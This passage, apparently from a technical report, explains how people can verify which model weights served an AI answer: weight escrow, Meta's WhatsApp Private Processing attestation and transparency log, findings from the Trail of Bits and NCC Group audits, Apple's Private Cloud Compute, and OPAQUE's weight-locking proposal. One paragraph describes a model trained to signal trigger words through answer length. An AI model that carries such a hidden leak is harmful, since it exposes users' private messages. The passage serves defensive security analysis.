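Repeating an answer also requires the weights, which the operator doesn't want to publish. Escrow is a compromise. On the day of release, the operator includes the weights' digest in the model's public name and deposits a copy of the weights with an independent party. The operator also commits to a condition for publishing them, such as a date or the point at which freely available models have matched this one in every dangerous ability the operator tracks. After publication, anyone can hash the files, compare the result with the digest in the name, and repeat the safety tests the operator reported at release.

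The independent party has to hash the weights itself before sealing them. If it accepts a file that the operator has already encrypted, the deposit could be 140 GB of random bytes. After hashing the weights, it should encrypt the copy under a key split among several people, with a threshold that still allows decryption if a share is lost. The operator should also deposit the code, data list, recipe and calibration file. Without them, later investigators would have the weights but couldn't repeat the build.

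Publication can't be undone, so the condition for publishing weights should be chosen carefully. A fixed date could arrive while the weights are still dangerous. A condition based on other models requires somebody to judge whether it has been met, and the operator has an interest in saying it hasn't. It helps to name the judge in advance and to log the condition's exact wording on the day of release.

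The hospital can't wait years for an answer, so in the meantime the party holding the weights could run the disputed question on the sealed copy and disclose only the result. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, could in principle show that the answer came from the committed weights without anyone opening the deposit. It would not show how the operator made those weights. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, practical proofs of training existed in 2024 only for simple tasks such as linear and logistic regression.

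## Deployed systems and what auditors found

The hospital had to rely on the operator's records of its own servers to find out which weights had written its answer. With Meta's Private Processing, the user's phone checks the server first and sends nothing if the check fails. The service provides AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Meta built it so that its own staff can't read the messages, so the checks have to work against Meta as well as outsiders.

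Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 20, 2026) explains the service's design. Two security firms reviewed the service for Meta in the first half of 2025. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report Trail of Bits' review in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, and Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report NCC Group's in *Security and Privacy Assessment*.

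### From Meta's archive to a user's phone

The servers have AMD processors, and the ones that run the models also have NVIDIA GPUs. Each server runs a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's administrators can't read. A new program reaches users in seven steps:

1. Meta archives the program so that researchers can examine it later.
2. Meta sends the program's digest to Cloudflare, which runs the log.
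3. Cloudflare records the digest and returns a signed log proof, which gives the digest, the time, the type of item and a serial number.
4. Meta stores the proof with the program and delivers both to its servers.
5. When a virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor hashes the first software it loads. That software checks the rest of the system, and a loader checks every added program, model and prompt against its digest and log proof.
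6. A phone connects and sends a random number. The virtual machine generates a new key pair and bundles the random number with its log proofs and a revocation list. The security processor then signs a report containing the hash of the starting software, the hash of the new public key and the hash of the bundle.
7. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, looks for its own random number, and confirms that every log proof is valid, unexpired and unrevoked. Only then does it send the messages, over a connection that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

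Engineers call step 6 remote attestation. The phone compares the software's hash with a log proof, so an unlogged program fails the check. The hash of the public key ties the report to this connection, because someone who copies a genuine report to another machine doesn't have the matching private key. The random number shows that the report is new.

A phone checks only the front-end server it connects to. That server similarly checks the servers that run the models, so the phone depends on the front-end program to reject an unlogged model. Each virtual machine loads its application program once, at start-up, and has to restart to load another version, so the program can't be swapped between being checked and being used.

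While the phone is being assigned a server, its requests pass through a relay run by Fastly that hides the user's address from Meta. Without the relay, an insider could add a malicious program to the log, send one person's requests to it, and hope that no researcher examined that entry.

The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and Cloudflare's public key, but Meta lists no release key of its own among the keys that the app uses to check server software. Cloudflare's signature therefore shows that the program is in the log and also takes the place of the release managers' signatures used in the example fleet. Anyone who can submit a digest for production can get software accepted, so Meta's internal controls on submission are as important as a signing key. The white paper describes no root key above Cloudflare's key, so replacing that key requires an update to the app.

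A MAC would be useless for these proofs, because every copy of WhatsApp would contain a key that could forge them.

### Namespaces, expiry and revocation

Meta files each logged item under a namespace, a label that gives its purpose. The white paper lists 12 namespaces, including separate ones for the front-end's base image, the model servers' base image, the model, the prompts and the certificates of the chips. A phone or server accepts a proof only from a namespace it expects, so nobody can log something as a prompt and then run it as a program. Researchers can also see which part of the service has changed.

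Log proofs expire after a period that depends on the type of item. Meta releases base images weekly and lets their proofs last for weeks. It updates models irregularly, so their proofs last for months. Unlike TUF, the acceptance rules don't compare version numbers, so an old image remains acceptable until its proof expires or Meta revokes it.

One revocation list covers every type of item. Meta issues a new list every 3 hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. (Elsewhere, the white paper says the lists are refreshed daily.) The server passes the list to the phone, so an attacker who controls the server could keep presenting an old one, but for at most 24 hours after Meta revokes an item. The example fleet's timestamp record has the same limit. The drawback is also similar. If Cloudflare couldn't sign for a whole day, phones would have to refuse every server, although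 an outage of up to 21 hours would do no harm.

Expiry dates depend on a trustworthy clock. AMD's chip has a counter that the host can't influence, and the virtual machine sets it at start-up from an authenticated time source. Each phone also sends its own time, and the server uses the later of the two times. An attacker who turns back the host's clock therefore can't make an expired proof valid again.

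### What Meta logs but keeps private

Meta gives "eligible researchers" access to its programs, revocation lists and server identities, but not its models and system prompts. For those, outsiders can see only that Meta logged a new digest, and when. Meta stresses that the private items include no code.

A model can still leak information without containing any code. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give unusually long answers when a request contains certain words. Someone who saw only the sizes of the encrypted replies could tell which requests contained those words. The reviewers rated this risk low, and Meta had not resolved it by August 2025. An entry in the log wouldn't reveal such a model, because its digest looks like any other model's.

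Contracted reviewers saw more than the public. Hess and colleagues say that Meta's process was to share private items with outside firms under confidentiality agreements. The October 2026 white paper says only that Meta maintains these items internally. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts and judged them fit for their purpose. They identified the model that wrote the summaries as the public Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and noted that a second, private model checked the results. Outsiders have no access to a private model's weights, but they could in principle hash the public weights and look for the digest in the log, provided that Meta logged the same files and hashed them in a known way.

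Meta also delays releasing an image to researchers, typically by up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that a supplier hasn't yet announced. At the time of the 2025 review, a base image's proof lasted three weeks, so researchers might first see an image more than two months after phones had stopped accepting it. They could eventually discover a malicious image through the log, but the messages it processed would already be exposed.

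### How far users have to trust Cloudflare

Meta states in a footnote that the log is "a simple log maintained by a third party", not a Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs each numbered entry separately, and Hess and colleagues found nothing that cryptographically links one entry to the next. A later reader therefore has no short proof that the old entries are unchanged, and two researchers have to compare every entry to check whether they saw the same log.

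The phone also receives no inclusion proof, only a signed statement from Cloudflare that it recorded the digest. Cloudflare could sign a digest and never list it, or show an entry to some readers and not others. That alone wouldn't let it read any messages, because Meta runs the servers. But if people at Meta and Cloudflare cooperated, phones would accept a program that no researcher could find in the log. Anyone who stole Cloudflare's signing key and had access to Meta's servers could do the same.

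Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. In their view, the ultimate restraint on Cloudflare is the harm to its reputation if someone discovered that it had helped in an attack. That is a real restraint on a company that sells security, but it works only if someone can discover the cheating. Neither firm's review covered Cloudflare's own systems or how it guards its key.

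WhatsApp users can collect some evidence themselves through a report of each interaction, which includes the attestation, Cloudflare's signature, the namespace, the time and the serial number. If the public log later showed a different digest under the same namespace and serial number, the two signed statements would prove that Cloudflare had cheated. The reports are off by default, so most users won't have them.

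Such a report would have partly helped the hospital. It shows which software the phone reached, but it doesn't prove to an outsider what the server answered. Both ends of an encrypted connection hold the same session keys, so a user could have written the answer afterwards. Proving the answer would take a separate signature on each one, as Sharif's draft proposes.

### What Trail of Bits found

Six consultants worked on the Trail of Bits review in February 2025, for a total of 12 engineer-weeks, with full access to the source code. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) counts 28 findings: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational, the label for problems that pose no immediate risk. By August, Meta had resolved 16 of them fully and four partly. The table covers seven of the findings that bear on signing, logging or attestation:

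| Finding | Severity | Status in August 2025 | Meta's fix or reply | White paper of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digests of private items left out file names | Low | Unresolved | Private items can't run code, and internal controls limit the risk | Doesn't say how Meta computes these digests |
| Phones and servers didn't check namespaces | High | Resolved | They now have a list of trusted namespaces | Each service has its own policy, and phones accept base images only from the front-end's namespace |
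| Log proofs never expired | Informational | Resolved | Lifetimes by type, with three weeks for base images | Weeks for base images and months for models, plus the revocation list |
| A failed check didn't stop the service | Low | Resolved | The service no longer starts after a failure | Servers load items only after checking their proofs |
| Outsiders couldn't reproduce the images | High | Partly resolved | Automatic builds with provenance checks, and work toward reproducible builds | Promises binaries, but not reproducible builds |
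| Attestation wasn't tied to Meta's machines | High | Partly resolved | Meta logs its servers' identities, which it considers sufficient, and plans stronger checks | Lists server identities among the logged items |
| The log relied on one honest party | Informational | Unresolved | Cheating takes two companies, and later versions will allow cryptographic checks | Still not a Merkle tree |

Meta hashed each file in a private folder, sorted the digests by file name, and hashed the result without the names. Someone could therefore rename the files without changing their order, and the logged digest would still match. If the folder contained one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones, renaming the files could make the server use the wrong text as its prompt for long conversations.

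Meta's reply addresses the worst case, a disguised file that runs code. At the time of the review, the model servers loaded weights in a format that allowed this, and Meta has since switched to software that can't load that format. But swapping prompts or weight files can still change the answers without running any code. The review's opening summary says Meta resolved the problem, but its detailed check of the fixes says Meta did not. Hess and colleagues recommended packing each folder into a single archive and hashing it, which would have covered the names.

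The missing namespace check was more serious. Phones would have accepted a proof from a log meant for testing, which might have had few access controls and no monitoring. An insider could have logged a malicious image there and used it for real messages. Meta's first fix limited phones to a list of trusted namespaces but didn't let them require a particular type of server. The service-specific policies in the October 2026 white paper appear to fix that.

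Hess and colleagues suggested re-signing everything in the log every 24 hours so that old proofs would quickly become useless. Meta chose longer lifetimes and a revocation list with 24-hour signatures. The two approaches give almost the same protection against an old image that Meta knows is dangerous and wants to block. But if Meta doesn't notice the danger or doesn't want to revoke the image, phones will accept it for weeks under Meta's approach.

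To test the check on private items, the reviewers changed a file so that it no longer matched its digest. The checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway because a link between two start-up tasks was missing. A phone couldn't have detected this. An operator can easily overlook this mistake if it tests only with valid files, so the example operator should regularly give its servers a bad release and confirm that they refuse it.

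Reproducibility matters because a log of digests helps only if somebody can tell what the logged programs do. Changing a single instruction could be enough to create a backdoor. When the review began, Meta staff built one of the start-up programs by hand, and a single engineer could have replaced it without a second person noticing. Meta now builds its programs automatically from recorded sources or checks them against recorded digests. This protects Meta against its own engineers, but outsiders still can't rebuild an image and compare the result, so they have to search the finished programs for anything suspicious, which is much harder.

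### Keys from other people's chips

The attestation finding was that a phone could verify that a genuine AMD chip had signed the report, but not that the chip belonged to Meta. Hess and colleagues note that keys extracted from some AMD processors are freely available online. An insider could have used one to pass off an ordinary computer inside Meta's network as a protected server. AMD still issues seven-year certificates for the affected chips and, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, cannot revoke an individual chip's certificate.

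Meta responded by logging a digest of each certificate for the chips it uses. Outsiders can search the log for chips with known problems, and an unexpected chip leaves a record there. But Meta accepts the identity that a server presents when it first joins, so an entry doesn't rule out earlier tampering with the chip.

Trail of Bits rated the risk of hardware attacks high and only partly resolved, while NCC Group considered such attacks infeasible as long as the log includes the devices' identities. The Trail of Bits assessment seems too cautious about outsiders, who can't easily reach Meta's servers, but about right for Meta itself, which can. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys without the hardware vendors' help, so Meta's white paper overstates the protection when it says that defeating its attestation would require collusion with those vendors.

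Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures with numbered seals. Meta's security staff and outside reviewers would inspect new hardware when it arrives, and the staff would then watch its installation and apply the seals. Opening an enclosure would cut the power and erase the server's key. With these measures, other people would hold some of the physical evidence. The white paper mentions standard physical security and closer monitoring of the servers, but no outside inspectors.

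In early 2025, the signed report also contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could have copied its key and report, then impersonated it to other phones without further access to the chip. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high severity, and Meta fixed it by adding the number described in step 6. A fleet operator that uses attestation needs the same protection, so that a compromised server can't pass verification with an old report from an uncompromised one.

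### What NCC Group found

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and made 21 findings, according to its *Public Report* (2025). Meta fixed 16 of them. Of the remaining five, four were low risk and one was informational. Meta accepted the risk for four of those five and left the other for planned development.

Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group considered the missing expiry check one of their three most notable findings, because an attacker could have used an old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. Trail of Bits rated the same problem informational. NCC Group's view is more convincing, since such a rollback requires no forgery. NCC Group also warned that one type of server might pass for another. Log proofs now include a time and a namespace to address these two problems.

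The reviewers had enough access to report high confidence in the design, but they set a stricter standard for users without that access. In their view, fully verifiable transparency would require open source code, reproducible builds and attestation for every item. Until then, users have to trust Meta not to add malicious behavior to the parts they can't inspect.

Both reports are useful evidence because they describe specific failures that Meta then had to fix. They are also limited, because Meta paid for both and the reviewers examined code from early 2025, before some of the changes in the current white paper. For example, Trail of Bits commented on the plan to run programs in separate containers but didn't review the finished software.

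### A shared secret in the same system

Private Processing also contains a scheme that works like a MAC. Meta needs to limit how often each person uses the service without learning who sent which request. It therefore gives phones anonymous tokens, which they later spend. In simplified form:

1. The phone picks a random value *x* and hashes it to a point *H(x)* on an elliptic curve. It hides the point behind a random mask and sends it to Meta.
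2. Meta multiplies the hidden point by its secret number *k* and returns the result.
3. The phone removes the mask, which leaves *T = kH(x)*.
4. To spend the token, the phone sends *x* and a hash of *x* and *T*. Meta recomputes *T* from *x* and *k*, and accepts the token if the hashes match.

Only someone who knows *k* can compute *T* directly from *x*, so creating and checking tokens require the same secret. This is suitable here because only Meta needs to verify the tokens. No phone holds *k*, and nobody needs to show a token to an auditor.

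But users also needed protection from Meta, and they couldn't check its work with a secret that only Meta knew. Trail of Bits found that Meta could have used a different key for one person, or returned a wrong result in step 2, and then recognized that person's token later. It rated both problems medium. Meta therefore had to add public-key checks. Phones now get Meta's public key through Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same one. Meta also sends a proof that it used the matching *k*, which the phone can check with the public key.

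### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for its devices. Since the service began in 2024, Apple has kept a public append-only log of its server software. A device sends a request only to servers that can attest that they are running software in the log.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, its first use outside Apple's data centers. These servers have Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only programs it has cryptographically approved. A device can thus distinguish Apple's approval from an entry in the log, whereas Cloudflare's signature combines the two in Meta's design.

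Apple promises to publish all the binaries for inspection, and its promise covers more software than Meta's. It treats every part, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, as something that could expose user data, and applies its transparency rules to all of them. It doesn't rely only on the protected virtual machine to keep out the rest of the server. Apple also offers research tools and, through its bug bounty program, access to live servers in a research mode.

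The extension adds an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. This addresses the problem that Trail of Bits found at Meta, where a key from any AMD chip could pass as a server's. If devices accept only machines listed in the ledger, such a key would be useless, but the announcement doesn't explain how devices use the ledger.

For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors. An attacker who extracts a key from one vendor's chip would still have to defeat the other's. As with the root keyholders, the benefit depends on whether both chips can be compromised together. A flaw in Intel's design wouldn't affect Google's chip, but someone with physical access to the server could attack both.

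The announcement doesn't mention model weights. "All binaries" normally means programs, and Apple has an obvious reason not to publish the weights of models it developed with Google. It could log digests of the weights without revealing the weights themselves, as Meta does. If it doesn't, a researcher could verify every program on a server and still not know whether Apple had changed the model. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

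Both companies built these systems for private user data, which they have a strong reason to prove they can't see. Their documents don't cover the servers behind their other AI products, and attestation in one service is no evidence that a company uses it in others.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal for developers whose customers run valuable models on their own machines. The weights stay encrypted until a machine proves through attestation that it meets the developer's conditions. The proposal uses attestation to protect the model from whoever runs the server, whereas Meta and Apple use it to protect users from the company that runs the model.

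*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a protected program gets the key to decrypt a model's weights. The program first asks a key broker for a single-use random challenge. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires it, then signs evidence that includes the challenge, a hash of the running program and a temporary public key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it.

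Unlike signatures, this would make the example operator's copied files useless to a thief without the key, and it would deny the key to a server that skipped its checks. But the decryption key is a shared secret, so if all 5,000 servers receive the same encrypted weights, a key leaked from one server decrypts every copy. The broker also has to be online when servers start, like the central checking service considered earlier. A developer can later withdraw access by refusing to issue the key again, but that doesn't affect a copy that somebody has already decrypted and saved.

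OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the protocol's logic works as written, but not that any particular machine can enforce it.

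The proposal also has the weakness that Trail of Bits found in Meta's attestation. According to Pogorelec, a valid signature can't show whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. The risk may be greater with the proposal, because the machine is in the building of a customer the developer doesn't fully trust.

The three systems compare as follows:

| System and item | What it logs | Who can check the item | What stays hidden |
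|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's programs | Digest, type and time, in Cloudflare's log | Eligible researchers, sometimes after an embargo | Unpublished source code, and a way to reproduce the images |
| Meta's models and prompts | Digest, type and time | Meta, and in 2025 also reviewers under confidentiality agreements | The weights and the prompts |
| Meta's server chips | A digest of each chip's certificate | Eligible researchers | Whether anyone has extracted a chip's key |
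| Apple's server software | Software releases | Anyone who inspects the published binaries | The announcement doesn't say whether the log covers weights |
| Apple's hardware on Google Cloud | Every machine in the service | The announcement doesn't say who can read the ledger | Whether anyone has tampered with a listed machine |
| Weight Custody Manifest (proposal) | Pogorelec describes no public log | The key broker checks each machine | The weights, except on approved machines |
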